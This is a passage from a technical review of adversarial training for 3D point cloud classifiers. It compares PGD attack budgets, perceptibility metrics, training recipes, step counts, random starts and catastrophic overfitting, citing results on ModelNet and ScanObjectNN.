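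Huang and colleagues' results can't be compared directly with Sun and colleagues' to tell which network is more robust. Ten steps of untargeted PGD with δ = 0.02 succeeded on 74.1% of clouds against Huang and colleagues' DGCNN with ordinary adversarial training. Sun and colleagues' adversarially trained DGCNN misclassified 38.0% of clouds under 200 steps with an l∞ budget of 0.05. The first attack appears to have succeeded about twice as often, despite a smaller average change and far fewer steps. It may have gained by concentrating on influential points, or the clouds may have been half the size. The training also differed, since Huang and colleagues used four attack steps per cloud and an l2 limit.

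The targeted and untargeted results in the PointCAT paper aren't comparable with each other either, because the targeted attacks use four times the budget and five times as many steps.

### How accuracy falls as the test budget grows

Comparisons are much safer within one study. In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Sun and colleagues used several budgets to attack the same kinds of network, all adversarially trained at 0.05. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ModelNet40 under these attacks, with the clean accuracy and the standard 0.05 result from the main paper.

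| Test budget (l∞) | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 87.7% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| 0.02 | 63.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.04 | 46.2% | 70.9% | 61.3% |
| 0.05 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| 0.06 | 25.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% |

All three networks lose a good deal of accuracy well below the training budget of 0.05, though none collapses at 0.05 itself. DGCNN holds up best at first, losing about five percentage points for each additional 0.01 up to 0.04. It then loses 8.9 points between 0.04 and 0.05 and 13.1 between 0.05 and 0.06. PointNet has lost more than a quarter of its accuracy by 0.02.

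The test budget also affects how the networks compare. DGCNN leads PCT by 2.1 percentage points at 0.02, which could be mistaken for a tie, and by 12.9 points at 0.05. Testing only small shifts would miss most of the difference between the two designs.

How demanding a budget is depends at least as much on the dataset. At a test budget of 0.06, DGCNN keeps 84.2% accuracy on ModelNet10, 48.9% on ModelNet40 and 25.6% on ScanObjectNN. ModelNet10 has only ten classes, so an attacker has fewer similar categories to push a cloud towards.

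These figures don't show what would happen if the networks trained with a different budget. Sun, Koenig and colleagues also varied the test budget and kept 0.05 for training. Ji and colleagues trained at 0.20, but with other attacks, other networks and a different kind of test, so their results can't isolate the effect of the training budget. We therefore don't know from this evidence whether training at 0.03 would give better results against small shifts, or whether training at 0.08 would make the drop beyond 0.05 less steep.

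### Other ways to measure a shift

All of the limits so far compare each point with its own original position, so they can register a large change when the cloud hasn't changed. If two points 0.5 apart swap places, the cloud is still the same set of points and looks identical, and the network's output can't change because the network ignores the order of the points. Yet each point has moved 0.5, far outside an l∞ budget of 0.05.

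Chamfer distance and Hausdorff distance avoid this by comparing each shifted point with the nearest original point, whichever that is. Ji and colleagues use both to measure how visible an attack is. Chamfer distance averages the squared distances:

$$D_C(X, X') = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x' \in X'} \min_{x \in X} \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2$$

Hausdorff distance keeps only the largest one:

$$D_H(X, X') = \max_{x' \in X'} \min_{x \in X} \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2$$

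Here $X$ is the original cloud and $X'$ is the shifted one. Lou and colleagues use a version of Chamfer distance that adds the same average in the other direction, from each original point to the nearest shifted one, so it also increases when part of the object loses its points.

The two distances can give very different results. For example, one attack on 1,024 points on a flat tabletop might raise a single point 0.5 above the table, while another moves every point by 0.05, half of them up and half down.

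| Measure | One point moves 0.5 | All points move 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| l2, whole cloud | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Chamfer | 0.00024 | 0.0025 |
| Hausdorff | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The single stray point is ten times less serious than the rough tabletop by Chamfer distance, but a hundred times more serious by Hausdorff distance. The l∞ and l2 norms also rank the two changes in opposite orders. A person would notice both changes, the first as a stray dot and the second as a fuzzy surface, but none of the four measures shows which is more disturbing.

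In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the ten-step whole-cloud attack moved clouds by an average l2 distance of 0.6, and the version that moves every point equally far moved them by 0.7. The two attacks were similar in size by this measure, but only the whole-cloud attack produced visible outliers.

### Why small shifts show up more in clouds than in images

*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* argues that small changes are easier to see in a point cloud than in a photograph. Texture and shading hide faint noise in a photograph, but a point cloud has neither, so people rely on depth and outline. The paper cites perception studies in which outlines mattered most for recognising a shape, while shading, texture and motion added little. A point that leaves the surface makes the outline spiky, which people notice. The paper's attack therefore penalises changes in local curvature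 as well as Chamfer and Hausdorff distance.

Attacks that ignore the surface seem to leave outliers. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) reports significant outliers in the clouds produced by PGD, and fewer when the attack limited changes in curvature.

Lou and colleagues go further and argue that visibility depends on where the change happens. People know that a tabletop should be flat, so they spot a small bump on it. They have no such expectation for the leaves of a plant. To find places where changes are easy to hide, the attack first estimates the curvature at each point $p$ from its $k$ nearest neighbours $q$:

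$$C(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q} \left| \left\langle \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p \rVert_2},\, n_p \right\rangle \right|$$

where $n_p$ is a vector of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface. On a flat surface every neighbour lies at right angles to $n_p$, so $C(p)$ is zero. The attack then looks for regions where this value varies a lot from point to point, and bends the surface there. An l∞ ball can't express the idea at all, since it allows a point on the tabletop and a point in the leaves to move equally far.

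The argument is plausible, but Lou and colleagues present it as an intuition, and the scores they use to support it are geometric. Attacks tend to do well on the scores they were designed around. In a comparison on PointNet, with every attack tuned to succeed on more than 96% of clouds, an attack that penalises the distance between neighbouring points had the best score for neighbour distance, but it did more than twice as badly at preserving the pattern of curvature as Xiang and colleagues' 2018 method. Lou and colleagues' attack did best on curvature, which it was built to preserve. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which attacks by changing topological features of the cloud, still relies on geometric scores to show that its changes are hard to see.

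The l∞ ball is more practical for adversarial training than the better-motivated measures because the attacker can enforce it by clipping each coordinate. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance have no comparably simple projection, because the nearest original point can change as the points move. Attacks based on them therefore usually use the slow C&W search, while PGD-7 needs only seven gradients per cloud.

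## How is the attack built into training, and what must change in the network?

Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training clouds as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst shifted version of each cloud. Mądry and colleagues write this goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

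where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over clouds $x$ and their labels $y$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD tries to solve with the weights fixed. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: to choose weights that leave even the best attack with a low loss. If the worst-case loss for a cloud is close to zero, no shift within the budget can fool the network on that cloud, whatever method the attacker uses.

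### Why the weight update can treat the shift as fixed

To lower this objective, the developer needs its gradient with respect to the weights. That looks difficult, because the worst shift itself depends on the weights and moves whenever they change. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967 that *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) applies to this problem, allows the developer to ignore the movement:

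$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) = \nabla_\theta L(x+\delta^*,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the allowed shift that most increases the loss. Any small further shift the attacker could make would increase the loss by almost nothing, so only the direct effect of the weights on the loss remains. The developer can therefore find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed, and train on $x+\delta^*$ as if it were an ordinary cloud.

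The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and real training has neither. Max pooling and the network's activation functions put kinks in the loss, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. The inexact maximum matters more, because PGD stops at a local peak, which is the worst shift only within some smaller region of the ball. The update lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that region, but not necessarily for one who can use the whole ball. The guarantee is lost too, because the loss can be low at the shifts PGD found and high at others.

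*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the update can even be misleading if the attack stops far below the true maximum. Sun, Koenig and colleagues saw what seems to be a case of this in PointNet. When they replaced max pooling with median pooling, PGD needed many more steps to raise the loss, so the seven steps used in training were far too few. The resulting network had 7.5% accuracy under PGD-200, compared with 16.1% with max pooling.

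Mądry and colleagues conclude that updating the network with the gradient at any worst shift lowers the worst-case loss, but this can fail when several shifts are equally bad. Suppose two shifts of the same cloud both reach the highest loss, and the gradients for two of the network's weights are (2, 1) at one shift and (−1, 1) at the other. A small update of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. An update against the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), lowers the losses by 4η and η. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a remedy from 2023 that likewise combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of each input. Running several attacks per cloud would make training much slower.

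In practice, one approximate attack per cloud works reasonably well. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training, and their networks withstood a range of other attacks.

### The training loop

One pass through the loop updates the weights once:

1. Draw a batch of training objects with their labels.
2. Sample 1,024 points from each object, rescale the cloud, and apply the usual random changes, such as small translations.
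3. Move each cloud to a random start within the budget.
4. With the weights fixed, run T steps of PGD on each cloud.
5. Compute the loss on the shifted clouds with the original labels, and update the weights once to reduce it.
6. Discard the shifted clouds and draw the next batch.

The shifted clouds are of little use after the update because the changed network may have different weaknesses. Training attacks each object again in the next epoch (one pass through the training set) from a new random starting point, so Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in attacking the same input from several starting points within one batch.

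The min-max objective uses only the shifted clouds in step 5. Some researchers also include the clean ones. For example, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) weight the clean and attacked losses equally in *Beyond Defenses*.

### What it costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. Training with T attack steps needs T + 1 forward-backward passes per update, so PGD-7 takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. Over 250 epochs on ModelNet40, with 9,843 training shapes, the network processes a cloud about 19.7 million times with PGD-7, compared with 2.5 million times in standard training.

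The measured slowdown can be smaller than the number of passes suggests. An attack step needs gradients only for the coordinates, so a program can skip the gradients for the weights, and data loading takes the same time regardless of the number of steps. Alonso and colleagues report that their method, which uses no attack steps, takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as standard training and is about twice as fast as adversarial training with PGD-20. By those figures, PGD-20 training takes only four or five times as long as standard training, although it needs more than 20 passes per update. For PGD-7, eight times the standard training time is therefore a sensible estimate for planning, but probably a high one.

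Testing is expensive too. Running PGD-200 on the 2,468 test shapes takes about 494,000 passes, as many as six epochs of PGD-7 training.

### The reference recipe

Sun and colleagues' 2021 recipe is the most useful one for point clouds because they applied it to three different kinds of network.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack in training | PGD-7, l∞ budget 0.05, steps of 0.01, random start |
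| Attack in testing | PGD-200, same budget, steps of 0.005 |
| Input | 1,024 random points, coordinates from −1 to 1 |
| Optimiser | Adam, which adapts the update size for each weight |
| Batch size | 32 clouds for PointNet and DGCNN, 128 for PCT |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 for PointNet and DGCNN, 0.0005 for PCT |
| Length | 250 epochs |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cut tenfold at epochs 100, 150 and 200 |

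Sun and colleagues improved the networks by removing part of PointNet, replacing the sampling in PCT, and changing the learning-rate schedule for all three. The table gives robust accuracy on ModelNet40 after adversarial training.

| Network | Original version | Adapted version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 33.6% | 37.9% | Alignment networks removed, new schedule |
| DGCNN | 58.7% | 62.0% | New schedule |
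| PCT | 44.2% | 49.1% | Sampling replaced, new schedule |

Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The changes help adversarial training work, but without it the adapted networks were still almost defenceless.

### Removing PointNet's alignment networks

PointNet's two alignment networks are called T-Nets. Each one looks at the whole cloud, computes a matrix $T$, and multiplies every point's coordinates or features by it:

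$$F' = F\,T$$

where $F$ has one row per point. The purpose is to turn objects into a standard position, so that the classifier copes better with rotated inputs.

The shared matrix is a weakness under attack. In the rest of PointNet, shifting one point affects only that point's features until the pooling step. With a T-Net, shifting a few influential points can change $T$, and with it the features of every point in the cloud. For example, if the attack makes the matrix rotate the cloud by an extra 5 degrees, a point at distance 1 from the axis moves by 0.087, which is as far as an attacker can move any single point directly within the budget. Even points that the attacker did not shift are moved this way. Sun and colleagues found that this effect of the T-Net made adversarial training unstable.

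In a separate comparison in the study's supplement, removing the T-Nets raised PointNet's robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9%. Results varied widely between runs, though the exact spread is unclear. The supplement reports 34.1 ± 5.59 and 37.9 ± 3.76, but another of its tables, which covers five runs with different random seeds, lists the same 3.76 as a variance. If the ± figures are both variances, the standard deviations are about 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points, and with five runs each the improvement is probably real. If they are standard deviations, the 3.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

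Removing the T-Nets also removes the part of the network meant to make it robust to rotation, which Sun and colleagues did not study. A robot that sees objects from unknown angles would need another way to handle rotation, such as training on randomly rotated clouds. That may reduce robustness to shifts. In their 2020 study, Sun, Koenig and colleagues got better results from adversarial training when they stopped rotating the training clouds at random.

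The same study also trained a PointNet without T-Nets, using PGD-7 and a budget of 0.05, but the network reached a robust accuracy of only 16.1%, less than half the 37.9% reached in 2021. The 2021 recipe included random rotations, used attack steps of about 0.007 instead of 0.01, and followed PointNet's default training settings. The two studies may also have scaled the clouds differently. No experiment separates the effects of these differences, so a low robust accuracy in another paper may be due as much to the training setup as to the network.

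### Replacing farthest point sampling in PCT

The original PCT uses farthest point sampling to choose which points to keep, called anchors, and then summarises the neighbourhood of each one. Adversarial training shifts the cloud differently each time, so the anchors change and the network receives summaries of different places on the same object. Sun and colleagues say these inconsistent local features make the training ineffective.

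Two layers of EdgeConv, the neighbourhood operation from DGCNN, replace the sampling. EdgeConv computes a feature for every point, so there are no anchors to choose. The attention layers stay the same but work on all 1,024 points instead of 256. Attention compares every point with every other, so each layer computes 16 times as many attention weights.

EdgeConv doesn't remove every abrupt change, because a point's neighbours can change too. Sun, Koenig and colleagues left DGCNN out of their 2020 training experiments for this reason, but in 2021 it was the most robust of the three networks. This is probably because a small shift usually replaces only a few of a point's 20 neighbours, with new ones about as far away as the old, whereas the same shift can change many of the anchors.

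The 4.9-percentage-point gain in PCT comes from the new sampling and the new schedule combined. Sun and colleagues don't report separate results for each.

### Cutting the learning rate in steps

The learning rate sets the size of the weight updates. PointNet's original schedule lowers it exponentially, while DGCNN and PCT lower it along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues got noticeably better results by keeping the rate constant for long periods and dividing it by ten between them.

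The schedules differ most in the middle of training. A cosine schedule over 250 epochs would be at 65% of its initial rate at epoch 100 and at 35% at epoch 150. The stepwise schedule keeps the full rate until epoch 100 and then drops to 10%, so the network makes large updates for longer and then has 150 epochs of much smaller ones.

The schedule's effect is clearest in DGCNN, because its design didn't change. Its robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points, or about 81 of the 2,468 test shapes. Over five runs, the adapted version averaged 61.7%, with a standard deviation of about one point if the supplement correctly labels the spread as "variance". The schedule probably helps, though the gain could be somewhat smaller or larger than 3.3 points.

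Sun and colleagues don't explain why lowering the learning rate in steps works better, but Mądry and colleagues' training curves offer a clue. On one of their two image datasets, the loss on attacked images dropped sharply each time they cut the learning rate. The attack changes with every weight update, so smaller updates may give the network a steadier target.

### Cheaper training

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer attack steps, at the risk of training against attacks that are too weak. Researchers have developed faster forms of adversarial training for images, but there seems to be no dedicated study of them for point clouds. Two recent methods for point clouds are designed to reduce the need for the attack instead.

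Alonso and colleagues' method, MAPR, works without adversarial training. It gives the network 17 extra numbers per point that describe the local curvature and the arrangement of nearby points. It also makes a second copy of each cloud, slightly rotated and jittered, and penalises the network when its predictions for the two copies differ. Under an l∞ PGD-20 attack on ModelNet40, DGCNN was 50.2% accurate with MAPR, 42.6% with adversarial training and 7.5% with standard training.

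These results don't show that MAPR can replace the reference recipe. Alonso and colleagues trained their adversarial baseline with an l2 limit of 0.05. Whether it applies to each point or to the whole cloud, that limit allows only shifts that an l∞ limit of 0.05 would also allow, and it excludes most of those. Half of the training loss also came from clean clouds. A network trained with Sun and colleagues' stronger attack might well have beaten MAPR. On real scans from the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, neither method helped much against the l∞ attack. DGCNN kept 7.2% accuracy with MAPR and 6.2% with adversarial training.

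In *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024) train the network to make its output depend as little as possible on the shift, and gradually increase the weight of the adversarial part of the loss. They say this removes the need to search explicitly for adversarial examples. However, their complete training loss still contains the inner maximum, and they report no training times, so there is no evidence that the method needs less computation.

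### Does robust accuracy fall late in training?

Robust overfitting occurs when accuracy on attacked test data falls late in training while the network keeps improving on attacked training data. In image classifiers, it often begins soon after the first large cut in the learning rate. No dedicated study seems to have looked for it in point cloud classifiers.

The reference recipe would leave plenty of time for a late decline in accuracy. ModelNet40 is a small dataset, and the network sees every shape 250 times, 150 of them after the first learning-rate cut. Randomly sampling the points and altering the clouds may counteract the decline. Sun and colleagues report no accuracy curves during training, so we can't tell whether their DGCNN would have done better than 62.0% if they had stopped earlier. Alonso and colleagues test every network after the last of 100 epochs, so any late decline would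 lower their figures.

Picking the epoch with the best test result would be unfair because it would tune the network to the test set. ModelNet40's standard split has no validation set, but a developer could hold back 1,000 of the training shapes and attack them with PGD-20 every few epochs. Each check would take 20,000 passes, about a quarter as many as one epoch of PGD-7 training.

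## How much do the number of steps and the random start matter?

An attack with too few steps produces weak shifts and misses more damaging ones. A network trained against it learns to resist only the weak shifts, and a network tested against it looks more robust than it is. The random start affects both training and testing, because it can place a coordinate too far from the most damaging position for a few steps to reach.

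### How far the attack can travel

Each step moves a coordinate by α, so T steps move it by at most Tα. Let $k = T\alpha/\varepsilon$ be this travel distance in units of the budget. If the gradient sign for a coordinate is positive at every step, the most damaging allowed offset is +ε. A coordinate that starts at a random offset $u$ between −ε and ε ends at

$$\min(u + k\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$$

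It falls short of the limit if $u$ is below $(1-k)\varepsilon$. Since $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length 2ε, the share of coordinates that fall short is

$$\frac{(1-k)\varepsilon + \varepsilon}{2\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{k}{2}$$

for travel distances up to 2ε. These coordinates miss the limit by anything from zero to $(2-k)\varepsilon$, or $(1-k/2)\varepsilon$ on average. The mean final offset over all coordinates is therefore

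$$\varepsilon\left[1 - \left(1-\frac{k}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

| Attack, with a budget of 0.05 | Step size | Travel | Coordinates that fall short | Mean final offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, steps of ε/7 | 0.0071 | ε | 50% | 0.75ε |
| PGD-7, steps of ε/5 | 0.01 | 1.4ε | 30% | 0.91ε |
| PGD-20, steps of ε/10 | 0.005 | 2ε | 0% | ε |
| PGD-200, steps of ε/10 | 0.005 | 20ε | 0% | ε |

While the loss is roughly linear, each coordinate adds its offset times the size of its gradient to the loss. The random offsets are independent of the gradient, so an attack with a mean offset of 0.75ε achieves about 75% of the loss increase that the budget allows. The same seven steps of ε/7 would achieve all of it if they started from the clean cloud. With a random start, only one point in eight has all three coordinates at their limits after the first attack in the table, and about one in three does after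 the second.

The first row is the training attack from *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020), another version of their study of adaptive attacks. They use steps of ε/T for attacks with fewer than ten steps and ε/10 for longer ones. This ensures that the attack can reach the largest allowed shift from the clean cloud, but not from a random start. A step size of at least 2ε/T, which is about 0.0143 for PGD-7 with a budget of 0.05, would fix this without extra computation. The steps would be coarser, and nobody seems to have tested whether that matters for point clouds.

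Gradient signs change during a real attack, so the table understates how much a short attack loses. PGD-200 can cross the whole allowed interval ten times, which leaves it plenty of steps to correct earlier moves.

### What the random start buys

A random start can help when the gradient at the clean cloud is zero or misleading. PointNet gives some points zero gradient, and an attack that starts from the clean cloud leaves them in place until other points have moved, whereas a random start shifts them at once. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) instead moves a point in a random direction whenever its gradient is zero. If training always attacks from the clean cloud, the network can also learn a loss surface whose gradient there points away from the most harmful perturbations. With a random start, the attack computes its first gradient at a randomly shifted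 cloud.

The PointCAT experiments give a rough idea of how much the random start matters. Huang and colleagues attacked each network with IFGM and PGD, using ten steps and the same step size and l2 limit for both. IFGM normally starts at the clean cloud and PGD at a random position, so the start is probably the main difference between them. The table gives the untargeted success rates on ModelNet40 against networks with ordinary adversarial training. CurveNet is a network that groups points along curves on the surface.

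| Network | IFGM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 78.2% | 82.6% |
| PointNet++ | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| DGCNN | 71.8% | 74.1% |
| CurveNet | 55.4% | 60.5% |

PGD also had the higher success rate in all 24 other combinations of network and defence on this dataset. A random start therefore seems to help an untargeted attack by a few percentage points, even though it reduces the attack's reach. The results for targeted attacks, which used 50 steps, are less clear. PGD did better on three of the four adversarially trained networks but worse on DGCNN, with 61.8% against 66.0%.

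In training, the random start might also help by adding variety to the shifted clouds. Evidence from images suggests that variety in the final shifts matters little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used ten-step PGD to train networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In one version, they pushed every final pixel change to the edge of the budget, so the network never trained on smaller changes. Its robust accuracy was 50.6%, versus 50.5% for ordinary PGD. But they didn't test PGD training without a random start, so whether the start itself helps remains an open question.

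### More steps in training

Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained PointNets with 1, 7 and 20 attack steps and compared several ways of pooling the point features. Their own method, DeepSym, sorts the values of each feature and combines them with a small learned network. SoftPool also relies on sorting. The table gives accuracy under PGD-200 with a budget of 0.05.

| Training attack | Dataset | Max pooling | SoftPool | DeepSym |
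|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | ModelNet10 | 27.3% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| PGD-1 | ScanObjectNN | 16.8% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| PGD-7 | ModelNet40 | 16.1% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| PGD-20 | ModelNet40 | 18.5% | 40.5% | 47.0% |

Only the last two rows allow a direct comparison. Increasing the steps from 7 to 20 raised robust accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with DeepSym and 10.4 with SoftPool, but by only 2.4 with max pooling.

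The 2.4-point gain with max pooling could be due to chance. In the supplement to the 2021 study, Sun and colleagues trained an adversarial PointNet with five random seeds, and the standard deviation was about 1.9 points if the supplement labels the spread correctly. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, which is more than the 2.4-point gain but only about a fifth of the 13.4-point gain. The five runs used a somewhat different training recipe, and networks with other pooling methods may vary more or less.

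Sun, Koenig and colleagues say the PGD-20 run otherwise used the same training settings as the PGD-7 run, so a change in how the training clouds were rotated doesn't seem to explain the gains.

The step size did change, however, from ε/7 to ε/10, and the total distance the steps could cover doubled from ε to 2ε. If the gradient signs stay constant, the mean final offset rises from 0.75ε to ε. The PGD-20 network therefore trained on shifts that were larger as well as better optimised. PGD-7 with steps of 0.0143 could cover the same distance as PGD-20. If it produced a similar gain, developers could get the benefit without running 13 more attack steps.

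The reference recipe reached 37.9% with max pooling, only seven steps and a travel distance of 1.4ε, so other parts of the training setup can evidently matter more than the number of steps.

The single-step results are harder to judge because the PGD-1 and PGD-7 models were trained with different recipes. On ModelNet10, a max-pooled PointNet had a robust accuracy of 27.3% after PGD-1 training and 79.7% after training with the 2021 recipe and PGD-7. On ScanObjectNN, the figures were 16.8% and 23.7%. The two recipes differed by 21.8 points on ModelNet40 even when both used PGD-7. One step is probably worse than seven, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

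*ART-Point* (2022) comes closest to a proper test of the number of attack steps used in training. It trains PointNet on ModelNet40 against the most damaging rotations of each cloud and finds that the benefit levels off above about ten steps. Step size also mattered. Steps of 0.1 radians produced an average loss of 5.3 on the attacked clouds, compared with 11.3 for steps of 0.02, and the best setting was 0.01. Ten steps may not be enough for point shifts, though, because a point-shifting attack has 3,072 coordinates to optimise, while a rotation has only three angles.

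### More steps in testing

Adversarially trained PointNets with max pooling scored 72.8% under FGSM, 24.3% under 200 steps of BIM, and 16.1% under 200 steps of PGD. The drop from BIM to PGD is hard to attribute to the random start, because the two attacks also use different step sizes.

BIM starts at the clean cloud and takes steps of ε/200, or 0.00025. A coordinate reaches its limit only if all 200 steps go in the same direction. If 60 of them go the other way, it ends at 0.4ε. PGD takes steps of 0.005, which are 20 times as large, so a coordinate that starts on the wrong side can cross the whole interval in 20 steps. BIM's lower success may therefore be due more to its small steps than to its start at the clean cloud.

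The scores may not come from the same trained network either. Sun, Koenig and colleagues don't say whether the networks in the FGSM and BIM tests were trained with PGD-7 or PGD-20, though a comparison across pooling methods offers some evidence.

| Pooling | BIM, 200 steps | PGD-200 after PGD-7 training | PGD-200 after PGD-20 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 24.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| SoftPool | 47.6% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
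| DeepSym | 52.5% | 33.6% | 47.0% |

If the BIM scores come from the networks trained with PGD-20, PGD lowers accuracy by 5.5 to 7.1 points more than BIM does across the three cases. If they come from the networks trained with PGD-7, the difference ranges from 8.2 to 18.9 points. PGD-20 training is more likely because the differences vary less, so BIM's 24.3% should probably be compared with 18.5%, not 16.1%.

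The number of test steps needed depends on the network. Sun, Koenig and colleagues attacked their PGD-20-trained PointNets with different numbers of steps and found that accuracy usually settled by about 200. With median pooling, however, accuracy was still falling at 1,000 steps, so a PGD-200 score for that network is too high. Sun and colleagues also test with 200 steps in the 2021 study, but they don't report how accuracy changes with the number of steps for DGCNN or PCT. Those networks use neighbour connections that can change during the attack, so we can't assume that their accuracy settles as quickly as PointNet's.

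### Restarts

An attacker can also run PGD several times from different random starts and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network. If each run fools the network on a particular cloud with probability $p$, then the probability that at least one of $r$ independent runs does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^r$$

A cloud with a 20% chance of failing in one run has an 89% chance of failing in at least one of ten. Restarts therefore matter a lot if many clouds fail in only some runs, but little if nearly every cloud fails in every run or in none.

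Image researchers often test with restarts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, use ten runs of 50 steps. The two studies by Sun and colleagues report no comparison between one run and several, and there seems to be none elsewhere for adversarially trained point cloud networks. Ten runs of PGD-200 on the ModelNet40 test set would take about 4.9 million passes, roughly as much computation as two standard training runs. Restarting the attack only on the clouds still classified correctly after the previous run would take less computation.

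There also seems to be no experiment on point-shifting attacks that compares training the same network with and without a random start, or that varies the number of attack steps used in training while keeping the travel distance fixed.

### When single-step training collapses

Single-step training needs only two passes per update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported in *Fast is better than free* that a random start was enough to make it work on CIFAR-10, although image researchers had for years considered it useless against stronger attacks. They trained with FGSM and a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range, and tested each network with ten runs of 50-step PGD.

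| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

With the same speed-ups, single-step training took about 12 minutes and PGD-7 took 69. Starting from the previous batch's shift gave 42.4%, nearly as good as a random start.

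Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network's loss surface had become so curved near each image that a single long step along the gradient no longer led to a damaging change, while several shorter steps still did. The training loss is low at that point, so a developer who measures accuracy only under the training attack would not notice the collapse.

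Wong and colleagues suggested that the network overfits to a narrow set of shifts. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range, so the network never trains on anything in between. A random start with a step of ε leaves about half of the values inside the range. A step of 2ε moves all of them to the edge again, and robust accuracy returned to zero.

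Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed. Their experiment with PGD at the edge of the budget shows that a network can train on such shifts alone and still become robust. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the shift shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a single step of length $k\varepsilon$, with $k$ between 0 and 2, the root mean square change per pixel value is

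$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{k^2}{2} - \frac{k^3}{6}}$$

With a step of 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. So they trained with plain FGSM from the clean image and reduced the step to 7/255. With early stopping, the network's robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a full step of 8/255. This is strong evidence that the randomness itself was not essential.

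The random start doesn't prevent the collapse at larger budgets either. In their tests, single-step training worked up to a budget of 6/255 without a random start and 9/255 with one, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero even with the random start. Training can also still collapse if it runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

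*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps training recover after a collapse has begun. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to fail. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. This result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the one based on shorter shifts, since a few batches of PGD would also repair a badly curved loss surface.

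Later work has produced many remedies. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a nearby random position point in different directions. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists others, such as learned starting positions and larger shifts without clipping, but finds that they don't adequately explain the mechanism. The title of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) offers another explanation.

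Using several attack steps does not fully prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness collapses suddenly. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a collapsed network recognises a pattern that the attack adds to the image, and they extend this analysis to multi-step training. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

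The evidence for point clouds is thin but mildly reassuring. PGD-1 with a step of ε is the same training attack as Wong and colleagues' basic random-start version. The PointNets that Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained with it kept between 27.3% and 45.2% robust accuracy on ModelNet10 with the three pooling methods in the table, so none had collapsed to zero by the end of training. Liu and colleagues also trained with a single step, but without a random start, and their PointNet kept some resistance to a ten-step whole-cloud attack.

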